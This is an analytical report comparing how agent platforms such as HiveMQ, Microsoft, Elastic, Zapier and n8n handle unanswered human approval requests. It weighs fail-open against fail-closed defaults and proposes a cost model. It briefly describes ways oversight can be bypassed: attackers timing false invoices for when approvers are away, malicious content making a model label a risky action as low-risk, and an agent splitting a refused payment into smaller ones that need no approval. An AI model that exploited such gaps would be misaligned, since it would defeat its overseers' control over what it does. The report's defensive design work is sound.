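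When an AI stage cannot decide on a request, Microsoft's default is to pass it to the next stage. This is sensible if a person comes next, but two of Microsoft's own examples together show how it could go wrong. In one, an AI stage screens expenses, and a condition then sends amounts above 5,000 dollars to a manager and approves the rest. In the other, the AI model can't decide on a 400-dollar expense because its instructions tell it to approve anything under 500 dollars and reject anything over 300. If that expense went through the first flow, it would be approved without a decision from either the AI or a person.

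If that 400-dollar expense went through the first process and followed the default route to the condition, the flow would approve it even though neither the AI model nor a person had decided. Microsoft doesn't specify whether an undecided request goes through the condition this way, so a maker should test it. For payments, it is safer to put a manual stage directly after the AI stage. Microsoft recommends ensuring that sensitive requests, including financial transactions, reach a person.

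An AI stage can also stall an approval. These stages use Copilot Credits, and Microsoft warns that without enough credits the approval "stalls and doesn't proceed". If the AI stage comes before the manager's stage, the manager may never receive the request, so sending her reminders would not help. The company needs an alert when its credits run low.

Naming the same person in more than one stage makes the flow fail. This could easily happen at a small company if the finance reviewer stands in for an absent manager.

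Multistage approvals have been slow to leave preview, the stage at which Microsoft advises against production use. Microsoft planned to release them fully on 15 October 2025, according to a notice reproduced by itelio (2025). Another notice from itelio gave 28 October for the AI stages, but a later update said Microsoft had postponed them. Microsoft's instructions still describe both multistage approvals and AI stages as previews.

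A **request for information** pauses an agent flow until somebody fills in a short form in an Outlook email. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) also described adding it to an agent as a tool, for uses that include explicit approval. According to Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop*, the flow uses the first reply and does not process later ones. Asking several people therefore makes a reply more likely, but a hurried approval counts even if someone who reviewed the request more carefully rejects it later. If the form has a yes-or-no field for approval, the maker should make it required, or the first reply might not contain a decision.

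Microsoft doesn't give a timeout for these requests or say what happens if nobody replies. It suggests asking people to provide the information "at your earliest convenience", which sets no deadline. A maker could try setting a timeout on the action and adding a "has timed out" branch, as in Power Automate, but should test this before relying on it.

The one clear rule concerns computer use, in which an agent operates software through the screen. If the agent needs confirmation, it can email a human reviewer, and the email shows the date and time of the deadline. Microsoft says that the agent stops if no response arrives within the configured timeout. The pending action is then not carried out (the request fails closed), but earlier actions are not undone, so someone may find an order with only three of its five items entered.

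**Per-tool approval** is an in-conversation prompt that the Microsoft 365 Roadmap still listed as in development on 2 September 2026. Microsoft planned the full release for that month, but whether it has shipped is unconfirmed. A maker would switch it on separately for each tool. The user could approve or deny a single action, or approve the tool for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval leaves fewer requests to go unanswered, but a user who approves a 50-dollar payment this way may not see the next one. The roadmap entry gives no time limit or default outcome for when the user has closed the chat.

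## What happens to the action when the deadline passes

When nobody answers an approval request, the platform can do one of five things with the proposed action:

- refuse: the platform treats silence as a "no" and records it;
- skip: the agent leaves the action out this time and moves on, and it may propose the action again on its next run;
- carry out: the request fails open, so the agent acts anyway;
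- end the run with an error: the workflow stops, along with any later steps that had nothing to do with the action;
- stall: the request has no working deadline and stays open.

When a request to approve a payment times out, the agent can refuse the payment, skip it or end the run with an error. All three are fail-closed, meaning that the payment isn't made. A refusal leaves a record of why. A skip may leave no such record, and the agent may ask again later. An error leaves a failed run, and if that run was also paying other suppliers, some of them may go unpaid too.

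### Refusal

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is software for setting rules on what agents may do. *Chapter 5*, the approvals chapter of a Microsoft tutorial, uses a 5,000-dollar transfer to a vendor as an example of an action that needs a person's approval. The agent waits five minutes. If nobody answers, the result is DENY and the transfer does not happen. A developer can change this to ALLOW, though Microsoft expects that to be rare.

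Microsoft's example explicitly sets both the 300-second timeout and DENY. Microsoft calls DENY the safe default, so the toolkit probably also denies the action when a developer omits the setting, but developers can easily remove the doubt by setting DENY in the code.

This default applies only to actions that trigger an approval request. Microsoft's sample policy allows any tool that has no rule of its own, so the agent in the example can write files without approval. The sample code also identifies actions that need approval by looking for the phrase "requires human approval" in the rule's message. If somebody rewords the message, the code refuses the action without notifying the approver. Microsoft warns that people might not notice the problem until a real transfer fails.

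A language model can repeat a request after it is refused. In the share-order demonstration, written in September 2026 for Microsoft Agent Framework, the denial stands for the rest of the user's prompt once the program's five attempts have run out. If the agent repeats the request or requests a different tool that needs approval, the program refuses immediately without consulting the user. It also limits how many rounds of requests the agent can make in one prompt, and it treats a cancelled prompt or a broken keyboard connection as a denial.

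These limits come from the demonstration, not from Microsoft Agent Framework. The framework pauses before running any function the developer marked as needing approval, and the application around the agent determines how long to wait and what happens if no one answers. If that application reads the answer with the usual C# command for typed input, it waits forever.

Connic, a platform for running agents, also treats a timeout as a rejection, and by default the run then fails. The developer can instead let the run resume, and the agent then receives a rejection message and adapts. An agent that couldn't pay the supplier might sensibly email the accounts department, but it might also try several smaller payments that need no approval. A developer who chooses this option should therefore check what else the agent can do without approval.

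*Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, sample code from the durable-workflow software company Temporal, also waits five minutes by default. If nobody responds, the workflow completes with a timeout result and does not carry out the action. The timeout result is distinct from a rejection, so later steps can handle unanswered requests differently from rejected ones.

### HiveMQ's three lanes

HiveMQ's software carries data between machines, mainly in industry, and its platform includes agents that act on the data. A new agent carries out every action immediately, without asking for approval. To require approval, a company has to assign actions to "lanes", which HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* described as follows in August 2026.

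| Lane | What the agent does | HiveMQ's examples | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Acts without asking | Logging readings, publishing status updates | Not applicable |
| Supervised | Asks and waits | Adjusting thresholds, changing where alerts go | Applies the chosen timeout action |
| Controlled | Asks and waits | Stopping a production line, deleting records | Does not run the action |

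The agent uses the lane set for the individual action. If there is none, it uses the lane set for the current stage of its work, or else its default lane. If the agent uses a language model, its confidence can also change the lane. For example, if the autonomous lane has a threshold of 95 percent, an agent that is 97 percent confident acts without approval, while one that is 90 percent confident moves to a stricter lane. The same action may therefore need approval at some times and not at others.

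There are three timeout actions. "Continue" carries out the action as if a person had approved it, "Skip" leaves it out of the current cycle, and "Reject" cancels it. To find out which one applies, the agent checks these settings in order:

1. the timeout settings of the individual action;
2. the timeout settings of the lane;
3. the global fallback, which covers the whole agent;
4. the built-in default, which nobody can change.

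The built-in default and, initially, the global fallback are both set to Continue after 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes). A company that puts an action in the supervised lane and changes nothing else therefore gets a fail-open approval. With these settings, if the agent asked to make the supplier payment at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody answered, it would send the money at 5:05.

The approver might not hear about the request in those five minutes. According to HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request*, requests appear in a banner on the agent's page, and a card on the overview page shows how many agents are waiting. HiveMQ sends emails or webhook messages only if somebody has turned them on for that network. An approver who opens the request can see how much time is left and what will happen when it runs out.

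If an agent starts a cycle every minute and each request has a five-minute timeout, several requests may be open at once. With the timeout outcome set to Continue, the agent would carry out the action in every request that nobody answered. HiveMQ recommends matching the timeout to the interval between cycles.

Skip and Reject both leave the action undone, but only Reject records a refusal. HiveMQ recommends Reject where regulations require a recorded human decision, reasoning that the record then covers the decision either way. This interprets "human decision" loosely, because no human made one. An auditor would also need to see that the request timed out, which HiveMQ records.

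### Two conflicts in HiveMQ's documentation

HiveMQ contradicts itself about the controlled lane. It says a controlled action runs only after a person explicitly approves it, but it also applies the global fallback in any lane when neither the action nor the lane has its own timeout action.

Suppose an administrator puts the deletion of customer records in the controlled lane and sets nothing else. According to the lane's description, the agent leaves the records alone if nobody answers the request. But under the order of settings, the global fallback applies because neither the action nor the lane has its own setting, so the agent deletes the records after five minutes.

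HiveMQ's other instructions suggest that the deletion might well go ahead. The controlled lane's optional timeout action can be set to Continue, and HiveMQ tells users to set it to Reject, which would be unnecessary if the lane always blocked unanswered actions. For actions with their own approval settings, setting the timeout action to Continue makes the action supervised, and setting it to Reject makes it controlled. HiveMQ also suggests a short timeout with Continue for controlled actions at night, when nobody is there to respond, as long as running them without approval is acceptable.

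The lane's name therefore doesn't guarantee the outcome. An administrator who needs an action blocked should set Reject on the action itself, because that setting overrides the others, and then leave a test request unanswered to check that the action is blocked.

HiveMQ's account of the supervised lane has changed as well. In early July 2026, HiveMQ said that the agent runs a supervised action immediately and asks for feedback only to learn from it. By mid-August, HiveMQ said that the agent submits the action and waits for a reply. The company may have changed the product or corrected a mistake, but each version includes details that fit the other. The August sample for the supervised lane includes the question "Was this appropriate?" about a threshold the agent has already adjusted, and a button to revert it. In July, HiveMQ listed running the action after a timeout as typical for supervised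 actions, which makes little sense if the action has already run.

If the agent waits for an answer, an operator has five minutes to prevent a bad change; otherwise she can only reverse it, and another machine may already have acted on it. A company can find out which description is right by putting a harmless action in the supervised lane, such as a message to a test address, and checking whether the message arrives before anyone answers.

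HiveMQ also lets a person review the agent's reasoning before it plans any actions. The cycle continues whether or not anyone responds, and HiveMQ uses any response only to adjust later reasoning.

### Runs that end with an error

According to *waitForApproval*, from the search and security software company Elastic, the approval step waits 24 hours by default and fails if nobody has responded by then. In its example, a workflow asks for permission to cut a computer off from the network after a security alert.

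A refusal does less to stop the workflow than silence, which makes the step fail. When the approver declines, the step finishes successfully with the answer "false", and the workflow goes on to its next step. Elastic therefore tells builders to check the answer before acting on it. Without that check, the workflow would cut off the computer even after the approver had said no.

The result can also depend on the software version. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* describes a related step that collects written input instead of a yes or no. In one version, the step fails after 72 hours. In another, it has no default timeout and waits until someone responds, but Elastic cancels the run if the whole workflow has a time limit and reaches it. A company that changes versions could turn a stall into an error, or the reverse, without editing the workflow.

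*Request Approval action for Workflows*, from the monitoring software company Dynatrace, describes the same 24-hour timeout, compared with one hour for ordinary tasks. A timeout and a refusal both leave the task in an error state, which makes it easy to repeat the mistake described for Step Functions, where a workflow treats a refusal as an unanswered request and asks someone else.

In Kore.ai's platform for building agents, deleting one box from the workflow diagram can change what happens when an approval request times out. According to *Human Node*, the documentation for the approval step, the builder can let the step wait indefinitely or set a timeout, which starts at 120 seconds. By default, a timeout leads to an End node, the box that terminates the run. If somebody deletes that box, Kore.ai automatically switches the outcome to Skip, and the workflow continues with an empty answer.

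An empty answer is dangerous if the next step doesn't expect one. In Kore.ai's example, a manager reviews a blog post before the workflow publishes it. If the workflow publishes every post the manager has not rejected, and the End node has been deleted, an unanswered post goes live after two minutes.

Kore.ai's approval step can also fail because the connection through which another program calls the workflow has its own timeout. If that timeout expires before the workflow finishes, the workflow stops with an error, even if the reviewer has already responded.

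### Workflows that continue without an answer

With Kore.ai's Skip option, the outcome depends on what comes next in the workflow. The same is true of BlinkOps, where interactive steps wait for a person for at most 14 days, then complete automatically and the workflow continues.

Ordinary BlinkOps steps behave differently. If one runs out of time, it fails and the whole workflow fails with it, unless the builder has switched on "continue on error". Interactive steps are an exception, so the error that would otherwise have stopped the supplier payment never occurs. With a 14-day timeout, the payment could go like this:

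1. At 5 p.m. on Friday, the workflow asks for approval and pauses.
2. On Monday the payment falls due. An employee notices and pays the supplier by hand.
3. At 5 p.m. on the Friday of the following week, 14 days after the request, the step completes and the workflow continues.
4. The next step checks whether the approver declined. She did not, so the workflow sends another 48,000 dollars.

The workflow is fail-open, so it pays when nobody answers, because step 4 tests for a refusal instead of an approval, as can happen in Power Automate. The builder never chose this outcome. A workflow with no test would also pay, but its builder would probably notice the first time someone declined a payment and it went through anyway.

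Paying only after an explicit approval should prevent this. However, BlinkOps does not specify what answer an unanswered step passes on, so the builder should run a test with a short timeout to confirm that the next step won't treat that answer as a "yes".

Zapier, which connects online services through workflows called Zaps, makes the builder's choice more visible by giving its approval step separate settings for refusals and timeouts. The builder can have the Zap continue or stop after a refusal, and can choose "Skip and continue" or "End run" for a timeout.

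The two settings can combine to send a payment nobody approved. A builder who sets the Zap to stop after a refusal might reasonably put the payment directly after the approval step, with no further check, because a refused payment would never get that far. But if she also chooses "Skip and continue" for timeouts, the Zap sends the money when nobody answers. The builder can prevent this by choosing "End run" for timeouts or by adding a filter that lets the payment through only if the step's "Decision" field contains "approved".

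In Zapier, the builder also sets the length of the wait, from one minute to a number of weeks. Zapier does not give a default for the approval step. In its related step for collecting data from a person, the builder must set both the timeout and its outcome.

In n8n, another tool for building workflows, the builder has to switch on a time limit. *Chat*, the documentation for n8n's chat step, describes a "Limit Wait Time" option that resumes the workflow after an interval or at a fixed date and time. A fixed time suits the supplier payment because the builder can enter 9 a.m. on Monday instead of counting the hours from Friday. According to n8n's *Wait*, the general waiting step uses the server's clock and ignores the workflow's time zone. If the limit works the same way, 9 a.m. on a server set to New York time would be 2 p.m. in London.

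When the time limit passes in n8n, the workflow continues with no approval data. In its March 2026 guide to human oversight, n8n recommends checking for a response before checking whether it was an approval or a rejection. Approved, rejected and unanswered requests then follow separate routes.

A simpler workflow with only approval and rejection routes could also block the payment, but it would do so by treating the unanswered request as a rejection. In an earlier example in the same guide, a reviewer checks a customer email that an AI model has drafted. Approval sends the email, and rejection can return the draft to the model for revision. If an unanswered request takes the rejection route, the model may keep revising a draft that nobody has criticised and sending each new version to the same absent reviewer, while the customer gets no email.

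### Stalled runs

An n8n workflow with no time limit can wait indefinitely. n8n also has an approval gate for agents' tools, which pauses the workflow before the agent can, for example, send a contract. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains what happens if the reviewer approves or denies the action, but not what happens if the reviewer does neither.

ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage IT and customer service requests, lets a company run agents in a supervised mode that involves a person in their work. In the ServiceNow user forum thread *Agentic Workflow gets stuck after trigger*, adityavsing's runs had all stopped making progress within a few hours. A forum member recommended ServiceNow's support article "AI Agent Executions Stuck in 'Ongoing' Status Due to Supervised Mode Configuration".

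The article's title links supervised mode to stalled runs but doesn't specify how long they last or whether a missing approval is always the cause. adityavsing doubted that this explained the problem, because the same workflow had passed many earlier tests. A sudden failure of every run sounds more like a system fault than a series of absent approvers.

An open run may also prevent the next one from starting. *ServiceNow AI Agent Trigger Issue* (YashKumarV, 2025) describes an error that occurred because the user already had "an open or in progress agent conversation" for the same record. If an unanswered approval request had left that conversation open, it would block every later attempt to run the agent on that record. A reply suggested that supervised mode might be a factor, but the cause is uncertain.

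At least some ServiceNow runs end by themselves. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent* (2025), a developer who wanted to stop several runs sooner reported that one had been cancelled after a timeout of unknown length. Anyone setting up supervised agents should therefore leave a request unanswered in a test environment, note how long the run stays open, and try to start the agent again on the same record.

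A workflow built with Agno, a toolkit for building agents, can stall even when the developer has set a deadline. According to Agno's *Timeout*, approval steps have no timeout by default. If the developer adds one, Agno cancels the workflow when time runs out, unless the developer has set it to skip or approve the step instead. But Agno has no background timer, so it applies the outcome only when the application next tells the workflow to continue. If the application is itself waiting for the approver, nothing happens when the deadline passes.

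In Agno's own example, an agent drafts an email about a team lunch, and the reviewer sees a message that the draft "auto-approves in 5 minutes". If nothing calls the workflow until the next morning, the draft is approved only then, and the email may go out after the lunch. To get the draft approved on time, a developer has to add a timer that calls the workflow at the deadline. Agno gives applications the exact expiry time, which the timer could use.

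*Escalations*, from the automation company UiPath, lets the builder choose "Continue" or "End" for what the agent does after each possible answer, but includes no timeout or rule for what happens if nobody answers. If the builder lets a language model choose the approver and it finds no valid person, UiPath creates the task unassigned. That is better than sending a payment request to a stranger, but the agent may wait indefinitely unless somebody looks for unassigned tasks.

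Deleting such a task does not necessarily stop the agent. According to UiPath's developer documentation, the suspended agent receives the deleted task back and can handle the deletion itself. UiPath's sample code proceeds with an expense only if the task's answer is "Approve", so deleting an unanswered task would not authorise the payment. Code that checked only for a rejection might authorise it.

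### When there is nobody to ask

When a timer or an incoming message starts an agent, the user cannot answer its prompts, no matter how long the agent waits.

*User confirmation*, from the integration software company Workato, states that an action requiring the user's confirmation does not run if an automated process started the agent. Workato advises builders not to use such actions in automated processes. It suggests making a second version of the action that sends the request to a manager or another approver.

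Glean, which makes workplace search and agents, offers a way to remove the approval request. By default, an agent needs confirmation before it changes anything in another system, which blocks agents that run in the background or on a schedule. Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* describes a setting, switched on for each tool, that lets these agents act without waiting. With this setting, the agent would make the supplier payment immediately, without the five minutes that fail-open gives the approver, and there would be no unanswered request to find on Monday.

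### Default outcomes compared

The table shows what happens if the builder keeps the default settings, and the month of the documentation where known. "Not stated" means the vendor's instructions for the feature give no rule. For most products, the person who can change the outcome is the workflow's builder, who may not be an administrator.

| Product | Default wait | Default outcome | Can the company change the outcome? | Documentation |
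|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ, supervised lane | 5 minutes | Carries out the action | Yes, for each action, lane or agent | August 2026 |
| HiveMQ, controlled lane | 5 minutes | Contradictory: blocks the action or carries it out | Yes; Reject blocks it | August 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | 5 minutes in the tutorial | Refuses | Yes, in code | June 2026 |
| Share-order demonstration for Microsoft Agent Framework | 25 seconds in all | Refuses | Yes, in code | September 2026 |
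| Temporal, sample agent | 5 minutes | Ends the workflow with a timeout result | Yes, in code | Undated |
| Connic | Not stated | Run fails | Yes; the agent can continue with a rejection message | Undated |
| Elastic, approval step | 24 hours | Step fails | Not stated; the wait can be changed | July 2026 |
| Dynatrace | 24 hours | Task ends in an error | Not stated | Undated |
| Kore.ai, *Human Node* | 120 seconds if the builder sets a timeout | Ends the run | Yes, to Skip | March 2026 |
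| BlinkOps | Not stated; 14 days at most | Workflow continues | Not stated; later steps can test for an answer | Late 2026 |
| Zapier | Set by the builder | Chosen by the builder | Yes | August 2026 |
| n8n, chat approval | No limit | Stalls; with a limit, the workflow continues without an answer | Yes, through later steps | July 2026 |
| n8n, approval gate for tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Late 2026 |
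| Agno | No limit | Stalls; with a timeout, cancels the workflow at the next call | Yes, to approve or skip | Late 2026 |
| UiPath | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Late 2026 |
| ServiceNow, supervised agents | Not stated | Not stated; users report runs left in progress | Not stated | Forum posts, 2025–2026 |
| Power Automate | Up to 30 days | Run fails | Yes, with a timeout branch | August 2026 |
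| AWS Step Functions, Standard | Up to 1 year | Run fails | Yes, with a shorter timeout and a Catch clause | July 2026 |

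## When silence should block the action and when it should let it through

A company can usually change what happens when an approval request times out, so someone has to decide whether the agent should then take the action or skip it. Asking another person is often better than either, but that person may not answer, so the company still has to choose between the two.

### The case for blocking

When a request to approve a supplier payment times out, the approver hasn't agreed to it, and the company knows no more about the payment than when it decided that a person should check it. If the system fails open and lets the payment through, the approver has a limited time to object instead of being asked for permission, and she can't object while she is on leave.

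The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily the company can repair them. An employee can still make a payment that the agent wrongly held back, but the company may never recover one that went to a fraudster. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute, according to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for controlling what agents do (Errico, 2026). A fail-open setting could therefore repeat a mistake many times before anyone is back at work.

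Attackers can also pick an hour when nobody will answer. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that criminals launched 88 percent of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for ransom, and carried out 79 percent of data theft outside business hours. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026), the data came from 661 cases in 70 countries. A 40-hour working week leaves 76 percent of all hours outside business hours, which makes both figures less striking. Attacks at random times would produce nearly the same figure for data theft.

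Russian data show a clearer pattern. CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026) reports that the incident team at Bi.Zone, a security company, found that 37 percent of encryption attacks happened on Sundays, compared with the 14 percent expected from random timing. At least another 18 percent fell on the 15 public holidays of 2025 that were not on weekends, which made up about 4 percent of the year. Bi.Zone sells security services and has a reason to stress the danger, but both shares are far above what random timing would give.

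None of these attackers is known to have exploited an approval timeout, but the same planning would work against one. The intruders Bi.Zone described stayed hidden for about 40 days on average, and someone who can read a company's email for that long can find out when the approver goes on leave. If the system fails open, a false invoice sent on the Friday evening the leave begins would need no one's approval. The fraudster would gain nothing from that timing if the system failed closed.

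### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for blocking is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included fail-safe defaults among eight design principles for secure systems, crediting the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that nobody gets access unless there is a reason to allow it. Levchenko (2017) still used the original page in his slides for *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

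The argument is largely about which mistakes people notice. When a system that refuses access by default has a fault, it tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains. A fault in a system that allows access unless it finds a reason to refuse tends to let in people who should be kept out, and nobody may notice during normal use.

If the emails announcing approval requests stop arriving, a fail-closed default blocks payments, and suppliers start calling within days. Under fail-open, every payment goes out when its timeout passes, and the company may not discover for months that nobody has been checking invoices.

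Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to stored information, where a user who can't open a file can ask again tomorrow. But if a payment is blocked past its due date, approving it later doesn't undo the damage. Their principle is a good reason to prefer mistakes that people notice, but it doesn't show that those mistakes always do less harm.

AWS gives similar advice for agents. When no reviewer answers, it says the safe fallback is "typically blocking the operation". This wording allows exceptions, but AWS doesn't name any.

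Several proposed designs are stricter:

- *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, counts a timeout as a rejection, if the company has set a timeout at all.
- *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* offers only the choice to end or hold the action, so a timeout never carries it out.
- Errico only recommends denial when a human approval times out, but requires it as the default for "deferred" actions, which the system has paused because it lacks the information to judge them. For these he forbids fail-open altogether.

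Errico's distinction between ordinary approval requests and deferred actions makes some sense. For an ordinary request, the company has already identified the action and decided who should judge it. When the system defers an action, it hasn't yet determined whether the action is harmless, so it can't apply a rule that lets harmless actions through.

A company can choose to block actions when approval requests go unanswered (fail-closed) and still have actions go through when the software breaks (fail-open). *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the security software company Arcjet, explains that Arcjet's basic check allows the action if the check itself fails. The sample code detects this failure and refuses to continue, so a developer who leaves out those lines loses the protection. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a safeguard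 for robots, likewise warns against carrying out a language model's raw command when the program that checks commands has crashed.

### The case for proceeding

Some actions are meant to stop harm that has already begun, and blocking them lets the harm continue. For example, Elastic's request to cut off a computer after a security alert waits 24 hours by default. According to Sophos, an intruder needs 3.4 hours to reach the server that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network's users and their access. If the alert is genuine and everyone is asleep, the intruder could get there long before the request expires. The evidence about attacks outside business hours therefore supports letting unanswered defensive actions through at night, as well as blocking unanswered payments.

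The argument for letting silence count as approval is that ordinary work shouldn't have to wait. If an agent needs a particular manager's approval to email people about a team lunch, writing the email by hand may be just as easy. Arcjet recommends treating silence as rejection for anything irreversible, but accepts that it can occasionally count as approval when the stakes are low and not acting would do more harm than acting. It says the developer should record that decision in the code, so that nobody enables it by accident.

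If an action is harmless enough to go ahead without an answer, the company should consider whether it needs an approval request at all. Arcjet describes a queue that nobody has time to clear as worse than no approval step, because it creates evidence of reviews that never happened. A fail-open request is useful if somebody usually looks in time and would object to a bad action, but when no one is on duty it only slows the agent down.

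HiveMQ gives three options for agents that run at night or other unstaffed times. The company can send notifications to someone on call, run the agent only during staffed hours, or set a short timeout after which the agent acts without approval. HiveMQ restricts the last option to "actions that tolerate an unapproved run". The other two keep a person in charge, so a company should probably try them first.

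HiveMQ's test for reversibility is a good start for deciding which actions can run without approval. It covers whether the company can restore the previous state, how long that takes, and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before then. A changed alert setting may pass if nobody relies on it overnight. A supplier payment fails because the money leaves the company's control as soon as the bank sends it. An email to a customer also fails, even if its subject is trivial.

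HiveMQ's formal definition is harder to use than the two questions. Under that definition, an action is reversible only if someone can undo it "without a second operation". But HiveMQ gives threshold adjustments as an example of a reversible action, and changing a threshold back is a second operation.

An agent can also keep working while one of its actions is blocked. In Pan and Hou's *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and can work on other tasks until the answer arrives. Errico's specification makes an action wait if it needs the result of a deferred one, while unrelated actions should continue. An agent built this way could pay twenty other suppliers while one payment waits, so blocking that payment would lead to one late fee instead of a lost day of work.

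### A simple cost model

A simple model can compare the two defaults. It is this text's own illustration and doesn't come from a vendor or researcher. It uses three quantities:

- a is the chance that the approver would have agreed if she had answered;
- W is the loss if the agent carries out a wrong action, meaning one she would have refused;
- D is the loss if the agent omits a right action, meaning one she would have approved.

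If the agent proceeds, it makes a mistake only when the approver would have refused, so the expected cost is (1 − a)W. If it blocks the action, it makes a mistake only when she would have agreed, so the expected cost is aD. Proceeding is cheaper if (1 − a)W is less than aD, which is the same as:

W/D < a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is how many times larger the loss from a wrong action can be before blocking becomes the better choice.

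| Chance that the approver would have agreed (a) | Proceed only if W/D is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

For the supplier payment, W is 48,000 dollars and D is the late fee of 480 dollars, so W/D is 100. If the approver agrees to 95 percent of such payments (a = 0.95), proceeding costs 2,400 dollars on average and blocking costs 456. The company should block the payment unless a is above about 0.990. At 99 percent, blocking still costs slightly less, about 475 dollars against 480.

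The result depends heavily on D. If a late payment would make the supplier stop deliveries, costing the company 20,000 dollars, W/D falls to 2.4 and proceeding is cheaper once a is above about 0.71. If an employee notices the blocked payment half the time and pays by hand on Monday, D falls to 240 dollars, and proceeding is cheaper only if a exceeds 0.995. A clear message that the payment did not go out therefore makes blocking cheaper without changing the approval itself.

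For the lunch email, a wrong message and a missing one might be about equally annoying. W/D is then about 1, so the agent should send the email if the approver would have been more likely to approve it than refuse.

### Where the model fails

Estimating a from an approver's past answers may make it too high for unanswered requests. People may approve the easy requests at once and put off the doubtful ones, in which case an unanswered request is more likely than average to be bad. If an approver has allowed 999 of the 1,000 payments she answered, the estimate is 0.999, and the model would let the supplier payment through even though she hasn't answered that request. This matters less if she is on leave, since her silence then has nothing to do with the invoice.

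Past approvals are also poor evidence if the approver has stopped reading the requests, a habit that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Suppose our approver would have refused 20 of those 999 payments if she had read them. Then a is 0.979, the threshold falls from 999 to about 47, and the company should block the payment after all.

A short record is not enough either. If the true value of a were 0.990, an approver would still allow 100 payments in a row more than a third of the time. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 300 approvals in a row, and a small company may take years to make that many comparable payments.

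The model also treats bad requests as random, but attackers send them deliberately, and the default can change how many they send. If 40 payment requests a year go unanswered and all are genuine, fail-open costs nothing. If a fraudster learns about the setting and adds one false invoice, a falls to about 0.976 and the threshold to 40. The fraudster also chooses the amount, so W may be much larger than in the company's past mistakes.

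If a company sets different defaults for different risk levels, attackers can also target the risk classification. AWS warns that malicious content can cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. If low-risk requests go ahead when nobody answers, that classification could be enough to get the action through. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the decision, with the model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check. An agent that mistakes a fake invoice for a real one can also be very confident about paying it. Arcjet similarly recommends deciding by an action's consequences rather than the agent's confidence.

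Average cost is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the company. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 48,000 dollars costs 48 dollars on average, which a company can live with. A one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting its only copy of its customer records may look acceptable in the same calculation, but the company might not survive the loss to make further decisions. Losses can also happen together, while the model calculates the cost of each payment separately. One fraudster who changes the bank details of ten suppliers causes ten wrong payments in the same weekend.

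For these reasons the model is more useful for ruling out fail-open than for justifying it. If the payment fails the test even with a generous estimate of a, the company can rule out fail-open without further analysis. If it passes, the company still needs to consider who could send a false request and how bad the worst case would be.

### When blocking leaves the danger running

Fail-closed doesn't mean that everything is safe, because the proposed action may itself be the safety measure.

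In an example from HiveMQ, an agent monitors a production line. When a measurement fails its quality checks, the agent sends a request marked "CRITICAL" for permission to stop the line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the sample settings reject the request, so the line keeps running and may keep producing faulty goods.

HiveMQ may still be right to block the stop when nobody answers, because a false alarm could halt a factory for hours, and restarting some lines is slow and expensive. But the approver can approve the stop, reject it and continue production, or choose "Hold — send technician first". HiveMQ labels the first two options as high risk and the third as medium. The third isn't among HiveMQ's timeout actions, so an unanswered request leads to one of the two high-risk outcomes.

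The cost of leaving the line running also grows with time, but D is fixed in the model. Suppose a needless stop costs 20,000 dollars and faulty goods cost 2,000 dollars an hour. If someone will look at the line within an hour, W/D is 10, and the agent should stop the line only if the chance that the operator would have agreed is above 91 percent. If nobody will look for 14 hours, D is 28,000 dollars and the required chance falls to about 42 percent. The same request could therefore need one default at noon and another at six in the evening.

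Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of Saltzer and Schroeder's work, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside get out. Keeping the door shut in both directions would be simpler and would also stop thieves, but it could kill people in a fire. Similarly, before a company can call blocking an agent's action safe, it has to work out what would happen if the action didn't take place.

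### Holding actions

Besides blocking the action or letting it through, a company can often limit the harm until somebody can decide. The agent can take a holding action, which is a small, reversible step that a person has authorised in advance. Because the company has already given permission, the agent doesn't have to treat silence as consent.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe this arrangement for robots. Their system checks each action against a mission that a person has signed, and it normally rejects the action if anything is missing or out of date. The operator can also use a separate policy with narrow conditions to authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. In the researchers' tests, the system rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models proposed, but the tests covered attacks on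 the robot's mission and did not measure how well the emergency actions work.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, takes a milder approach for office software. If an agent requests an action it isn't permitted to carry out automatically, the server saves a draft and returns the reason the action was not carried out. A person can then review the draft, which is ready to use. The company can also let certain tools run automatically for a limited period.

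Holding actions could help with many of the requests that are awkward to block:

| Proposed action | What blocking leaves in place | Possible holding action |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier | An unpaid invoice | Prepare the payment as a draft for an authorised employee to release |
| Cut a computer off from the network | A possible intruder | Block its connections to the most sensitive servers |
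| Permanently block a bank account | An account that a fraudster may be emptying | Pause large outgoing transfers until the morning |
| Stop the production line | A line that may be making faulty goods | Set the goods aside and call a technician |

On the production line, calling a technician could be cheaper than either stopping the line or letting it run by default. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the operator would have agreed to the stop, and nobody else will look at the line for 14 hours. Stopping costs 4,000 dollars on average, and letting the line run costs 22,400. If a technician can arrive within an hour for 500 dollars and judge the fault correctly, the average cost is 2,100 dollars, including her fee and the risk of losing an hour's goods.

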